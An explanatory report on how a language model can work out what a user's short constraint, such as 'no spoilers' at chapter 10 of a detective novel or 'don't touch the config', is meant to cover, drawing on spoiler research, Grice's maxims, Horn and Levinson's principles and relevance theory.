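# How language models can work out what a user's stated constraint covers

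## What a short constraint leaves unstated

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies and carry out tasks. Users often limit what it may say or do, with phrases such as "no spoilers", "keep it simple" or "don't touch the config". This report calls a limit stated by the user a constraint, and everything the user means it to cover is its scope. Short constraints are nearly always underspecified, meaning that their wording leaves open something the model needs to know to follow them. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that deals with such gaps, studies how context and the speaker's purposes add to what words mean.

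For example, a reader might reach chapter 10 of a 20-chapter detective novel, ask a model for help with the book, and add "no spoilers". The model can recount the whole plot.

A recap of chapter 3 is mostly harmless when the reader asking for it has already read the chapter. But a model with access to the ending may emphasize details that only matter later. If the recap skims over the dinner and dwells on a missing glove, that emphasis reveals a clue the novelist meant to hide.

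Then the reader loses track of the characters and asks whether the victim's sister matters. Answering "yes" would implicate her, and answering "no" would clear her, which reveals about as much in a detective novel. Saying "I can't answer that without spoiling it" would come close to saying "yes". The model can still tell the reader who she is and what she has done in the first ten chapters.

If the user asks what to read next, the model could give the title of the sequel, which names a character whose life is in danger at chapter 10. Any bookshop displays that title, but it still reveals whether the character survives.

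Finally the reader asks how the book ends. The answer would plainly be a spoiler, but the reader has requested it. The reader may have given up on the novel and no longer care, may only want to know whether the last ten chapters are worth reading, or may have forgotten the constraint.

### The dimensions of scope

These requests raise different questions about what the constraint covers, and the same questions arise for constraints outside fiction. For example, a developer might say "don't touch the config" to a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands. The config, or configuration file, holds settings that a program reads when it starts.

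| What the wording leaves open | "No spoilers", at chapter 10 | "Don't touch the config" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which content | Only the murderer's name, or every event after chapter 10? | Only the values, or also the comments and layout? May the agent read the file? |
| Which works or objects | This novel, or also the sequel, the film version and other novels that come up in comparison? | One file, or every settings file in the project? |
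| Whether hints count | Is "keep an eye on the sister" allowed? | May the agent leave the file alone and write code that overrides a setting in it? |
| How long it lasts | For one reply, or until the reader finishes the book? | For this bug fix, or until the next release? |
| Which tasks it governs | Recaps, surely. Also an essay plan on the whole novel? | Edits, surely. Also a code review that merely recommends a change? |
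| Who may lift it | Only the reader, or also a friend who borrows the keyboard? | Only the developer who said it, or also a colleague on the project? |

People who handle spoilers for a living disagree on many of the same points. *The Television Spoiler Nuisance Rationale* (Perks and McElrath-Hart, 2016) draws on interviews with thirteen American critics, editors and reporters who cover television. Margaret Lyons of Vulture held that an episode is "fair game" once it airs, just as a match result is for a sports reporter. Jeremy Egner of The New York Times preferred to wait a few days before discussing the plot in criticism, and Eric Deggans of NPR thought spoilers mattered less after a couple of weeks. All three count from the broadcast, so none of their rules suits the reader at chapter 10, for whom a spoiler depends on how far they have read. Perks and McElrath-Hart also describe an older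 usage in which a spoiler had to come out before the first broadcast. Once viewers could record and stream, the word came to cover episodes that had already aired, since these could still be spoiled for anyone who had yet to watch them. *Spoiler Definitions and Behaviors in the Post-Network Era* (Perks and McElrath-Hart, 2018), a survey of 92 such late viewers, found that people who avoid spoilers watch on their own schedule but still judge other people's talk by the norms of the broadcast age.

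Just after a violent cliffhanger on *ER*, the critic Alan Sepinwall reported which actor's contract the show had not renewed. His readers inferred the outcome and wrote angry letters, and he decided they were right. The sequel's title likewise gives away part of the story through a fact from outside it. Emily VanDerWerff had the opposite experience with a photograph from the first episode of *Hannibal*, which upset many readers because it looked like a huge spoiler to anyone who had not seen the season. People who have not finished a story can't easily tell which facts would spoil it.

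It was just as hard to tell which works a constraint covers. Deggans named *The Walking Dead* in the title of an article and then discussed *Game of Thrones* and *Dexter*, which a reader could not have foreseen from the headline. As for content, Maureen Ryan, then at the Huffington Post, found that readers objected when she told them what characters did and what came of it, but not when she briefly said who a character was. That distinction works for the question about the sister unless the novel's secret is who she is.

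The interviewees agreed only that readers should have to opt in before they see plot details. An opt-in lets the person the constraint protects decide whether to lift it, and some people do want to. *Speculation on Spoilers* (Gray and Mittell, 2007) studied fans of *Lost* who went looking for plot points in advance. In an experiment in *Spoilers as Self-Protection* (Brookes, Rosenbaum and Ellithorpe, 2024), viewers were more likely to choose a spoiler if they worried about how the episode would make them feel.

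### Why speakers leave the limits out

A full statement of the reader's constraint would have to answer every question in the middle column of the table. It would be far longer than the request it accompanies, and most of it would be unnecessary, because most conversations raise few of those questions. Speakers therefore rely on listeners to infer the rest, and listeners usually can. A friend who hears "no spoilers" and sees the bookmark does not ask whether chapter 3 is off limits. Part of what the friend infers is implicature, which is meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it.

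Apart from saving effort, the reader keeps the constraint short because they cannot write the full list. To include the sister's secret, they would have to know that she has one. The developer has a milder version of the same problem, since they can easily name the file but would struggle to foresee that some installation script will rewrite it. Both rely on the listener, who knows the material better, to find boundaries they could not have drawn themselves.

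Friends can also repair a misunderstanding easily, because they can see a wince and stop mid-sentence. A model that sends a finished four-paragraph reply can't adjust it partway through in response to the user's reaction.

### Over-application and under-application

A listener can apply a constraint to cases the user did not mean it to cover (over-application), for example by refusing to recap chapter 3. A listener can also fail to apply it to cases the user did mean it to cover (under-application), for example by answering the question about the next book with a title that reveals a survivor.

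When a model applies a constraint too narrowly, the reader loses what the constraint was meant to protect, and nobody can give it back. The developer may be able to restore the config if the team keeps earlier versions of its files and someone notices the change before the program runs with the wrong settings.

When a model applies a constraint too broadly, the user doesn't get the help they asked for. The reader goes without the recap, and the developer's bug stays unfixed because the agent wouldn't read the file to see which database the program uses. Users can see an outright refusal and object to it, but a vague answer is harder to notice. If the model cuts everything from a recap that might conceivably matter later, the reader gets a dull paragraph and can't tell that a better one was possible. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error is more common.

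### What people count as a spoiler

There is no agreed definition of a spoiler for a model to look up. Spiegel (2025), in *The Fear of Knowing*, a collection of essays on spoilers, describes a range of definitions. Psychologists use a narrow one: "premature and undesired information about how a narrative's arc will conclude". Other researchers also count events before the ending. Some fans include casting news, set photographs and the soundtrack. Gizmodo's *All Trailers Are Spoilers Now* takes about the broadest view possible, that anything new from a film, "from a still image to a major twist", can be a spoiler to someone.

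What the model may say at chapter 10 depends on the definition of a spoiler. If only the ending counts, the model may talk freely about the sister unless she bears on the solution. Under the broadest definition, it may not mention even a chapter title from the second half. The narrow definition also covers only "undesired" information, so the ending is no longer a spoiler for a reader who sincerely asks how the book ends.

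Spiegel counts only revelations about important aspects of the plot as spoilers, and grants that importance can't be assessed objectively. Whether a detail is a spoiler also depends on where it comes in the story. In 1971 the humour magazine *National Lampoon* printed a list of spoilers that included "Raskolnikov did it" for *Crime and Punishment*. Spiegel points out that this spoils nothing, because the murder happens near the start and sets the story going. Hatzel (2020), in *Using Neural Language Models to Detect Spoilers*, likewise notes that a death can be a story's premise or its major turn.

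Researchers who build automatic spoiler detectors need labelled examples, and many use labels from the public. In *Fine-Grained Spoiler Detection from Large-Scale Review Corpora*, Wan, Misra and colleagues (2019) collected about 1.4 million book reviews from Goodreads, where reviewers can mark individual sentences as spoilers. Reviewers had marked 3.22% of the 17.7 million sentences. Each sentence was labelled only by the reviewer who wrote it, so agreement between annotators can't be measured, but the labels are still visibly inconsistent. One reviewer of *The Hunger Games* had marked "I found it very relatable" as a spoiler, a label that Wan and colleagues thought even human annotators would struggle to justify. Because reviewers' standards differed so much, Wan and colleagues judged their detector mainly on whether it ranked marked sentences above unmarked ones, which requires no fixed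 cut-off.

Film reviews show a similar looseness. IMDb requires reviewers to warn of spoilers, according to *Deep or Simple Models for Semantic Tagging?* (2020). In *IMDB Spoiler Dataset*, Misra (2022) found the spoiler tag on 26.3% of 573,913 IMDb reviews, but found it missing from more than a quarter of the reviews that contain the word "spoiler". A reviewer who promises "no spoilers" also uses the word, so this finding does not support Misra's conclusion that users have a one in four chance of reading a spoiler by accident.

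Two other labelling methods use more than one judge. On TV Tropes, where volunteers catalogue storytelling devices, the whole community reviews and edits the spoiler markings. Wróblewska, Rzepiński and Sysko-Romańczuk (2021), in *Spoiler in a Textstack*, collected the site's entries on books and found that editors had hidden only part of the sentence in 42% of the sentences with a spoiler. A single name may be all that needs hiding. For comments on Chinese video sites, *Interactive Variance Attention based Online Spoiler Detection for Time-Sync Comments* (2019) counts a comment as a spoiler if at least two evaluators tie it to the crucial plot, so a comment that only one evaluator flags is labelled harmless. Hatzel, working with Reddit comments, assumes that annotators agree well enough and notes that their level of agreement limits how well any detector can do.

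The detectors trained on these labels made both kinds of error. Wan and colleagues give the example of a parent's-guide style review of *Murder on the Orient Express*. Their system gave spoiler probabilities of 0.32 to 0.39 to lines on bad language, religion and romance, but 0.59 to a line explaining that this is a murder mystery and someone is killed. Words like "murder" and "killed" caused this error, as they did most of the system's false alarms. Detective fiction is prone to this kind of over-application. Its reviews also contain more real spoilers. Wróblewska and colleagues report that 7.5% of Goodreads reviews of mysteries, thrillers and crime novels contain spoilers, the highest share of any genre group. Hatzel could not reduce both errors together, because every model that caught enough of the real spoilers also hid an unacceptable number of innocent comments. These were small classifiers,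 much weaker than current language models. A model that understood plots better would make fewer errors of both kinds, but it would still have to decide how much risk of one to accept to avoid the other.

Psychologists have not settled how much harm a spoiler does. In 2011 Leavitt and Christenfeld gave students short stories with or without the ending revealed. University of California's *Spoiler alert* says the students enjoyed the spoiled stories more, while Rosenbaum (2025), in *Spoilers and the Narrative Experience*, says the study found no difference. Rosenbaum's own experiment with Benjamin Johnson used a fuller measure of enjoyment and favoured the unspoiled versions. Her review of the field concludes that the effects are small and depend heavily on circumstances, and Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of spoiler types on audience immersion*, still call them "complex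 and sometimes contradictory". The experiments are also a weak guide to what counts as a spoiler, because the researchers usually write the spoilers themselves, based on their own idea of what counts.

People also predict the harm badly. In experiments by Yan and Tsang, which Rosenbaum summarises, viewers who learned the outcome of a short film expected to enjoy it less but enjoyed it about as much. Viewers who learned events along the way expected no harm, but they enjoyed the film less. The abstract of *The misforecasted spoiler effect* (2016) also reports that people underestimate the harm when a spoiler reveals how a plot unfolds. If that also holds for novels, a careless remark about the sister could reduce the enjoyment of the reader at chapter 10 more than the reader would guess. The finding that learning the outcome does little harm is less safe to apply to a detective story, which,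 as Spiegel's *On the Origins of Spoilers* acknowledges, depends on the murderer's identity in a way that most fiction does not. Rosenbaum found only one small study comparing genres, and it used a superhero film and a comedy.

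## How Grice's maxims set the limits of a constraint

A listener who has no definition of a spoiler can still reason from the reader's choice of words, because a reader who wanted more or less protection could have said something else. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this reasoning in his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation". *Conversational Implicature* (Allott, 2018) quotes Grice's principles and reviews linguists' later work on them.

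### The cooperative principle and the maxims

Grice assumed that people in a conversation normally share a purpose, or at least accept one. According to his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what that purpose requires at the moment they speak. He listed more specific maxims under four headings. Under quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Under quality, a speaker should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Under manner, a speaker should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and put things in order.

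The maxims, which look like advice to speakers, matter here because a listener can expect speakers to follow them. In Allott's example, Benjamin asks Amelia whether she is having some chocolate cake, and she replies that she is on a diet. Her reply does not literally answer his question, but Benjamin assumes that it is relevant, looks for a meaning that would make it so, and concludes that she is declining the cake.

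Speakers can depart from the maxim of quantity by saying too little or too much. According to *Hey, guess what* (2026), a listener who hears unexpectedly little may infer that the speaker doesn't know more, while a listener who hears something redundant may wonder why it was worth saying. A developer who writes "don't touch the config, not even the comments" has mentioned something the ban might have covered anyway, so the agent can reasonably conclude that the developer means the ban strictly.

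Grice was writing about statements. What people convey through commands works in a similar way, but it falls outside his strict definition of implicature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out. The maxim of Quality needs the most adjustment, since a command is neither true nor false. Its nearest equivalent is that the speaker really wants the listener to obey. The maxim of Quantity carries over more easily, since a cooperative user states as much of the constraint as the model needs.

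Some critics doubt that implicature requires cooperation. Allott mentions a person who tells a stranger to get out of her way, or to be quiet at a concert. The two have no obvious shared purpose, yet the stranger understands. On Allott's view, the speaker only has to be rational and want the listener to understand. When a reader asks a model for help with a novel, there is also a shared purpose, so this dispute makes little difference to the cases here.

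### From "don't tell me the ending" to a permission

Listeners draw an inference from the quantity maxim when a speaker chooses a weaker sentence over a stronger one. A sentence is stronger than another if it entails the other but not vice versa. John Stuart Mill had already described this pattern in 1867, in a passage that Kent Bach quotes in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. If someone says "I saw some of your children today", the parent may infer that the speaker did not see them all, because a speaker who had would most likely have said so.

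Prohibitions turn the order of strength around. To say that someone saw all the children is to say more than that they saw some. But a ban on a part says less than a ban on everything, because the broader ban includes the narrower one. A model that obeys "don't tell me anything that happens" also keeps the ending to itself, while a model that obeys "don't tell me the ending" may still recount chapter 3. (The broader ban has to cover each part. "Don't tell me all of the plot" forbids only a complete account, and it suggests that the reader would like some of it.)

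*Numerals and scalar implicatures* (2011) argues that people read a number as "exactly" that many less often in contexts such as negation, which reverse which of two statements is stronger. "Quote three lines" suggests three and no more, but "don't quote three lines from the last chapter" doesn't suggest that the model may quote four.

Suppose a model has offered to go through the novel, and the reader replies, "Don't tell me the ending." Adapted to a command, Grice's general schema runs as follows:

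1. The reader has asked the model to keep back the ending.
2. "Don't tell me the plot" would have been a stronger request. It was just as easy to say, and it would have mattered to a model that was about to recount the plot.
3. The reader is cooperating, so a reader who wanted the whole plot kept back would have said so.
4. The reader knows whether they want that.
5. The reader therefore does not want the whole plot kept back.
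6. The reader can expect the model to reason this way and has done nothing to stop it.
7. The reader has therefore conveyed, without saying it, that the model may tell earlier events.

Without the fourth line, the argument would show only that the reader has not asked for a ban on the whole plot, and they might be undecided. Grice used quantity to derive this weaker kind of conclusion. In his example, two people are planning a holiday. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Grice's reasoning doesn't explain why a listener should infer ignorance in this case and a denial in Mill's. With commands, the stronger conclusion is usually safer, since people tend to know their own wishes better than they know where a friend lives.

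The argument also has a gap between its fifth and seventh lines. A reader who doesn't want everything kept back will accept some of the plot, but this doesn't settle which part. Events before chapter 10 are the obvious candidates. To show that the reader would also accept hearing about chapter 15, the model would have to repeat the argument with a different alternative, such as "don't tell me anything I haven't read". That alternative is about as easy to say as the original, and it is probably what many readers in the middle of a detective novel want.

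### Cancelling the permission

A reader who has said "don't tell me the ending" can add "in fact, tell me nothing." This cancels the implied permission to tell the rest, but the two requests are still compatible, because a model that tells nothing also withholds the ending. Grice called this explicit cancelability. The ban itself can't be canceled this way, because a model can't obey "don't tell me the ending, but do tell me the ending." The test for a statement is whether the speaker has contradicted themselves, and the equivalent for a command is whether anyone could carry out both halves.

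An implicature is also contextually cancelable if the same words would not imply it in another situation. If the reader had just said that they like to start every novel knowing nothing, "don't tell me the ending" would not suggest that it was fine to reveal the middle, and the reader would not need to add anything to rule that out.

Grice distinguished two kinds of implicature by how much they depend on the situation. A generalized implicature normally accompanies a particular form of words. "John went into a house yesterday" usually suggests that the house was not John's, whoever says it. Amelia's refusal of the cake is a particularized implicature, because it depends on Benjamin's question. The permission to discuss earlier events is close to the generalized kind, since the word "ending" itself suggests a contrast with what comes before. By contrast, "Don't tell me about the sister" would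 permit talk of the brother mainly if the model had been describing the family one by one.

Allott reports that several theorists see only a difference of degree here, because every implicature depends on both the words and the context. On either view, a model should be readier to give up a permission it has inferred than one the user has stated, because the user can take back an implied permission without changing the instruction.

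### Why "who did it" covers how and why

The same argument goes wrong with a slightly different request. Few readers who say "Don't tell me who did it" would accept being told the method and the motive. Yet applying the maxim of quantity would leave both open, because the reader could have added "or how, or why" and did not. A model that withheld the murderer's name but explained that the victim was poisoned because she was about to change her will would have spoiled most of the solution.

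Some of this follows from the literal request. If only one character gains from the old will, revealing the motive also reveals the murderer. But the reader would probably be annoyed to learn about the poison even if it pointed to nobody in particular, so the constraint seems to cover more than details that would identify the murderer.

The linguist Laurence Horn reduced most of Grice's maxims to two opposing principles that limit each other. The Q-principle tells speakers to say as much as they can, so a listener can infer that they did not mean anything stronger. The R-principle tells speakers to say no more than they must, so a listener may add what they could safely leave out. Horn illustrates both principles with statements. "He entered a house" suggests by the Q-principle that the house was not his own, while "He broke a finger" suggests by the R-principle that the finger was his own.

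Stephen Levinson's informativeness principle, or I-principle, resembles Horn's R: speakers should say no more than they need to achieve their ends. Allott gives the listener's version as "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified", and the one for Q as "What isn't said, isn't." In a detective story, the murderer, method and motive are normally revealed together, so a reader who mentions one can rely on the listener to think of the others. Relevance theorists such as Deirdre Wilson object that many of the inferences Levinson counts as implicatures are part of what the speaker explicitly says.

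For prohibitions, these principles lead to opposite views of the scope.

| Constraint | Scope by the Q-principle | Scope by the R- or I-principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Don't tell me the ending" | The ending only | The ending and whatever points to it |
| "Don't tell me who did it" | The murderer's identity only | The whole solution |
| "Don't touch the config" | That file only | The program's settings, wherever they are stored |

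A model would often under-apply constraints if it always followed the middle column, and over-apply them if it always followed the last. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raise the same problem for statements, asking why the listener should reason by R about the finger and by Q about the house when the two sentences have the same form.

Levinson tried to settle such conflicts by giving Q priority. Yan Huang gave priority to R, unless the speaker uses a contrasting expression that brings in Q. The philosopher Wayne Davis replies that the finger example is hard to explain under Levinson's order, and the house example is hard to explain under Huang's. Prohibitions raise the same difficulty. Levinson's order gives a plausible result for "the ending", but it would allow the model to reveal the motive. Under Huang's order, the motive is off limits only if "who" does not count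 as contrasting with "how" and "why". But if "ending" contrasts with "beginning", then "who" seems to contrast with "how" and "why" as well.

Levinson also proposes an M principle, under which unusual wording signals an unusual situation. A developer who writes "do not alter the contents of the configuration file" instead of "don't touch the config" may have considered what the constraint should cover and limited it to the file's contents. The wording is weak evidence of this, because some developers simply write formally, and Davis points out that "adult female horse" is longer than "mare" but often conveys nothing different.

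### What could decide between the principles

The topic under discussion is one possible explanation for why the same sentence has a narrow scope on one occasion and a broad one on another. Chemla and Singh begin the standard explanation of quantity inferences with contexts in which the weaker and the stronger statement are both relevant. If the model has just offered a chapter-by-chapter summary, the whole plot is under discussion, so a reader who excludes only the ending still allows the rest. If the model has instead asked, "Shall I tell you who did it, how, or why?", the answer "don't tell me who did it" still lets the model reveal the method and the motive. Said out of the blue, the same words cover the whole solution.

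The situation can determine whether a command sets an upper limit. *Taking stock of theories of the imperative* (Thomas, 2021) compares two uses of "just take one". It means no more than one when few strawberries are left, but sets no upper limit when a host is urging a reluctant guest to have some. Thomas traces the difference to the grammar of "just", but the guest still needs the situation to tell which meaning the host intends.

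Researchers have mostly studied these inferences where the topic is easy to identify. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* notes that 180 of the 185 natural examples in Julia Hirschberg's thesis were replies to a question. Users often state constraints without a question before them. If a conversation opens with "Help me with this book, no spoilers", the model must work out the topic from the task.

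The inference may also depend on what the speaker knows. Mill said that the inference in his example holds only if the speaker must have known whether the children they saw were all of them. For a constraint, the reader must know their own wishes and enough about the material to apply them. A reader at chapter 10 can judge whether they mind hearing about chapter 3. But they haven't yet discovered the sister's secret, so the model can't infer anything from their silence about it. It can infer more if the reader is rereading the novel, because they could have mentioned the secret.

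However, the speaker's knowledge does not explain the difference between "the ending" and "who did it". Any reader of detective stories knows that a murder has a method and a motive, and could have mentioned both. A speaker's lack of knowledge gives the model a reason not to infer a permission, but the model needs more than the speaker's knowledge to infer one.

The last candidate is what else the speaker could easily have said. Geurts, in *Quantity Implicatures*, builds the alternative to Mill's sentence by replacing "some" with a stronger expression "of about the same complexity". The same method works well for the config. The developer could have said "Don't touch any settings file" in nearly as few words, and choosing not to suggests that other settings files may be edited. "Don't touch the config or write code that overrides it" is much longer, so its absence gives the agent little reason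 to think overriding a setting is allowed. The rational speech acts model, in which the listener reasons about why the speaker chose these words over others, turns such comparisons into probabilities.

The length of a phrase is not enough to show what a constraint allows. "Don't tell me the solution" is as short as "don't tell me who did it" and bans more, yet a reader who uses the second phrase doesn't seem to be agreeing to hear the motive. Perhaps "who did it" is just the usual name for the solution of a murder mystery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example for statements. "Several athletes smoke" is stronger than "some athletes smoke" and no more complicated, but people who say "some" rarely mean to deny "several". The entry concludes that Grice's reasoning seems convincing in the textbook cases partly because everyone already knows the answer.

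Of the three, the topic explains the most, because it shows both why the two requests differ and why the scope of each can change. But a listener often has to guess the topic, and the guess depends on what the reader is likely to want from the conversation. Allott reports a related criticism of the Q-principle, that speakers generally make their statements as strong as their current purposes require, rather than as strong as they can.

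### Whether people draw the inference from commands and bans

Most of the examples above are statements, and experiments on instructions are harder to find. Katsos (2017) gives "Make some faces happy" as a command that conveys "some but not all", and credits the example to a 2004 study by Miller, Schmitt, Chang and Munn. This extends the quantity inference to commands, but the example is a positive command.

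Lawyers have their own version of the inference, a maxim that naming some things excludes the rest. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, tested it by giving participants the rule "No one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats" and telling them that Jim had come in with a pet rabbit. Under the maxim of quantity, the rule should allow the rabbit, because its writer could have said "animals", which is both shorter and broader. Yet only 36% of lay participants answered that nothing else was prohibited when the sentence appeared as an everyday rule, compared with 52% when it appeared as a law. A separate sample of law students, who had not yet taken a course on legislation, did accept the inference.

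The wording of the answers may exaggerate how broadly people read the ban. Participants had to choose between a rule that also excluded some other things, such as a rabbit, and a rule that let people bring in anything else. Someone who thought the rule did not address rabbits had no suitable answer. Participants were also less confident about this question than about many others in the study. Even so, the result suggests that many people treat the items in a ban as examples. That is hard to reconcile with a strong Q-principle, because a broader ban would have been so easy to state.

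*Do Linguistic Canons Matter?* (Chen, 2025) found a similar tendency with a positive command. The study surveyed about 1,500 American adults. In one scenario, a label on animal feed had to state "the ingredients from which the feed is made", and participants said whether it must also give the percentage of each ingredient. With no guidance, about 65% said yes when the instruction came from a law, and about 55% when a manufacturer gave it to a graphic designer. By the maxim of quantity, listing the ingredients should have been enough, because the manufacturer could have asked for percentages and did not.

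Chen reminded some participants that mentioning certain things usually implies excluding others, but warned them that this depends on context. The reminder lowered the share who required percentages by about 9 points in the legal version and about 12 points, to about 44%, in the designer version. Telling people to give the words their everyday meaning produced a similar fall in the legal version, so the reminder may only have made them think harder. That instruction did not lower the share in the designer version.

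Neither experiment tested a ban on one part of a whole, such as "don't tell me the ending", where the word itself contrasts the part with the rest. For bans that list a few items, the results suggest that a model relying only on the maxim of quantity would keep closer to the wording than many users expect.

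## How relevance theory narrows and widens the words of a constraint

Horn and Levinson needed two opposing principles to explain why "the ending" stays narrow while "who did it" widens to include the method and the motive, and they could not reliably say when each applies. The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who have developed relevance theory since the 1980s, explain both with one procedure. In their account, the listener treats the speaker's words as evidence of what the speaker meant, and narrows or widens their meaning until the remark makes sense as something worth saying.

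### Effects, effort and when to stop

In this theory, a remark is relevant to a listener when it combines with what the listener already assumes to produce a useful result, such as an answer to a question. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, call these results positive cognitive effects. The most important kind is a contextual implication, a conclusion that follows from the new information and the background together but not from either alone. For example, a passenger who sees a train pull in, checks the time and remembers the timetable can conclude that the train is late.

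Other things being equal, a remark is more relevant the more effects it has on the hearer and the less mental effort it takes to understand. Suppose Mary dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and phones her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat" because it lets her draw all the same conclusions and more. If the host said that either they were serving chicken or a certain sum was wrong, Mary could reach the same conclusions as from "We are serving chicken", but she would first have to check that the sum was right.

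Wilson and Sperber's cognitive principle is that human attention, memory and inference tend to go where they will produce the most effect for the least effort. Their communicative principle is that every utterance conveys a presumption of its own optimal relevance, meaning that it is worth the effort of understanding and is as relevant as the speaker was able and willing to make it. Someone who says "I've already written a third of the paper" therefore conveys that they have written only a third, since a larger share would have been more worth reporting. "Able" allows for speakers such as the reader at chapter 10, who can't mention a secret they haven't discovered.

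In the comprehension procedure, the listener tests interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is as relevant as expected. Starting with the easiest makes sense because a speaker who wants to be understood will try to make the intended meaning easy to find. Stopping at the first satisfactory one makes sense because a speaker who left two equally satisfactory meanings open would have given the listener needless work. *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading* points out that even a listener who follows the best possible procedure has no guarantee of finding the intended meaning.

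Listeners work out a remark's explicit content, its implications and the relevant background together, rather than settling the literal content first. In Wilson and Sperber's example, Peter asks whether John has paid Mary back, and she says, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter expects an explanation. Her words provide one only if he narrows "bank" to exclude river banks and the World Bank, and takes "go to the bank" to mean going there to withdraw money lawfully. If John usually uses a cash machine, Peter must also widen "bank" to include cash machines. The result is an ad hoc concept, BANK*, built for this occasion. It forms part of the explicature, the explicit content of Mary's remark once context has filled it in.

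### "Drink", "temperature" and "flat"

Wilson (2003), in *Relevance and lexical pragmatics*, argues that listeners adjust almost every word in this way. If "drink" meant drinking any liquid, "All doctors drink" would be too obvious to be worth saying, so a listener takes it to mean drinking alcohol, or drinking a lot of it. The same verb can set different limits in a constraint. "Don't drink tonight, you're driving" allows water, but a surgeon's "don't drink after midnight" may rule it out.

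Her second case shows where the limit comes from. Peter suggests visiting his aunt in hospital, and Mary answers, "I have a temperature." Taken literally, this is true of everybody. But Peter expects a response to his suggestion, so he uses what he knows about fevers and hospital wards to arrive at TEMPERATURE*, a temperature high enough to make the visit a bad idea. If he had suggested an evening on the sofa, a slightly raised temperature might not have been worth mentioning.

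Few things are strictly flat, so people widen the word "flat" to include things with bumps. Wilson points out that the bumps they accept get larger from an ironing board to a garden, then a neighbourhood, then a country. "Keep it simple" works in a similar way, since what counts as simple depends on whether the explanation is for a physicist or a child.

Sometimes a word is loose in only one direction. A student told that a lecture runs from 5.00 to 6.00 won't mind if it starts a few minutes late and ends a few minutes early, but will mind if it starts early and ends late. A user who asks for 200 words because that is a form's limit will likewise accept 190 but not 210.

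Carston (2010), in *Lexical pragmatics, ad hoc concepts and metaphor*, gives the example of "Let's dance", which conveys different concepts at a ball, at a Scottish céilidh and at a party with loud rock music. Speakers are unlikely to have a stored meaning for each occasion. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that people can easily judge how typical something is of a category they have never encountered, such as things that can fall on your head. Wilson takes this as evidence that people build categories as they need them.

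### "No spoilers" at chapter 10

Suppose a reader writes, "I've just finished chapter 10. Who are all these people again? No spoilers." The phrase "no spoilers" has no verb and doesn't identify a book. The listener is about to describe some characters, and so expects the phrase to specify what to leave out.

The word "spoiler" reminds the listener that spoilers give away plots and remove suspense, and that people let them slip through hints as well as plain statements. The mention of chapter 10 reminds the listener which events the reader already knows. The listener can easily assume that the reader wants to discover the rest by reading. So the listener should say who each character is and what they have done so far, but leave out what they turn out to be.

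That conclusion depends on what "spoiler" covers. The listener could hardly answer the question if it covered every statement about the plot, but could ruin the puzzle by saying "keep an eye on the sister" if it covered only outright revelations. The listener works back from the expected conclusion to SPOILER*, a sense of the word that makes the request sensible. SPOILER* is narrower than the word because it excludes events in the first ten chapters, and wider because it includes hints and a telling tone.

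The amount of adjustment needed depends on what "spoiler" means to begin with. The psychologists' definition requires the information to be "premature", so under that definition the known chapters were never spoilers. Wilson accepts that the line between a word's stable meaning and its adjustment in use is not always clear, and that people may draw it in different places.

The listener stops interpreting the constraint once they know how to answer. They have not decided whether it covers the film version or the title of the sequel, because the question about the characters didn't require them to. A different request can change what SPOILER* covers.

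| Request made with "no spoilers" | What the listener expects the words to do | What SPOILER* covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Who are all these people again?" | Keep later events out of a list of characters | Later events and hints about them |
| "Is the rest worth reading?" | Allow a verdict without giving away the plot | What happens later, but not the opinion that the ending is good |
| "I've finished it. Help me write a review." | Protect people who will read the review | Most of the plot, including chapters the user knows well |
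| "Which detective novels have the best twists?" | Let the user choose a book and still be surprised | What each twist is, but not the fact that there is one |

The review reverses the narrowing. The user has read the whole book, but the constraint now protects people who have not.

The same procedure applies to "who did it". People use "Hoover" for any vacuum cleaner because the brand is such a prominent example, and Wilson treats this as a kind of widening. Similarly, the murderer's name is the most prominent part of a mystery's solution, so "who did it" can stand for the whole solution. But if the model has just asked "Shall I tell you who did it, how, or why?", the narrow meaning already gives a relevant answer, so the listener has no reason to widen it.

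"Don't touch the config" also needs both widening and narrowing. Nobody can physically touch a file, so TOUCH* has to include editing it, deleting it and running a script that rewrites it. TOUCH* probably excludes reading, at least when the agent must read the file to fix the bug.

### Where the limit to this book comes from

The reader has not said which book the constraint concerns. *Context and Quantifier Domain* (Ruffino, 2009) describes a guest who brings cold beer to a party and tells the host, "Every beer is cold." The host understands this to be about only the beer the guest brought. This is domain restriction, an unstated limit on what a word like "every" or "no" ranges over. Philosophers disagree about how the limit becomes part of what the speaker communicates.

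Stanley and Szabó (2000), in *On Quantifier Domain Restriction*, place it in the hidden structure of the sentence. On their analysis, the noun carries an unpronounced variable of the form *f(i)*. Context supplies an object for *i*, and for *f* it supplies a function that takes the object to a set. For "spoilers", *i* could be the novel, and *f* could take a novel to everything one might reveal about it. The noun then stands for the overlap of two sets:

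restricted spoilers = {all spoilers} ∩ {things one might reveal about this novel}

"No spoilers" asks that nothing from this overlap appear in the reply.

Stanley and Szabó's main argument concerns sentences in which the domain varies, such as "In every room in John's house, every bottle is in the corner", where the relevant bottles change from room to room. They argue that "every room" can control which bottles are relevant only if there is a variable for it to control. A standing instruction such as "whenever I ask about a novel, no spoilers" has the same pattern, because the spoilers change with the novel.

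Stanley and Szabó argue that simple sentences contain the variable too, against a critic who might allow it only in such compound ones. In their example, a sentence stating that John failed exactly three Frenchmen is followed by one stating that in most of the classes he has taught, "he has". The second sentence naturally means that he failed exactly three Frenchmen in each of those classes. On standard theories of grammar, "he has" takes over the predicate of the first sentence, so the first sentence must already contain the variable.

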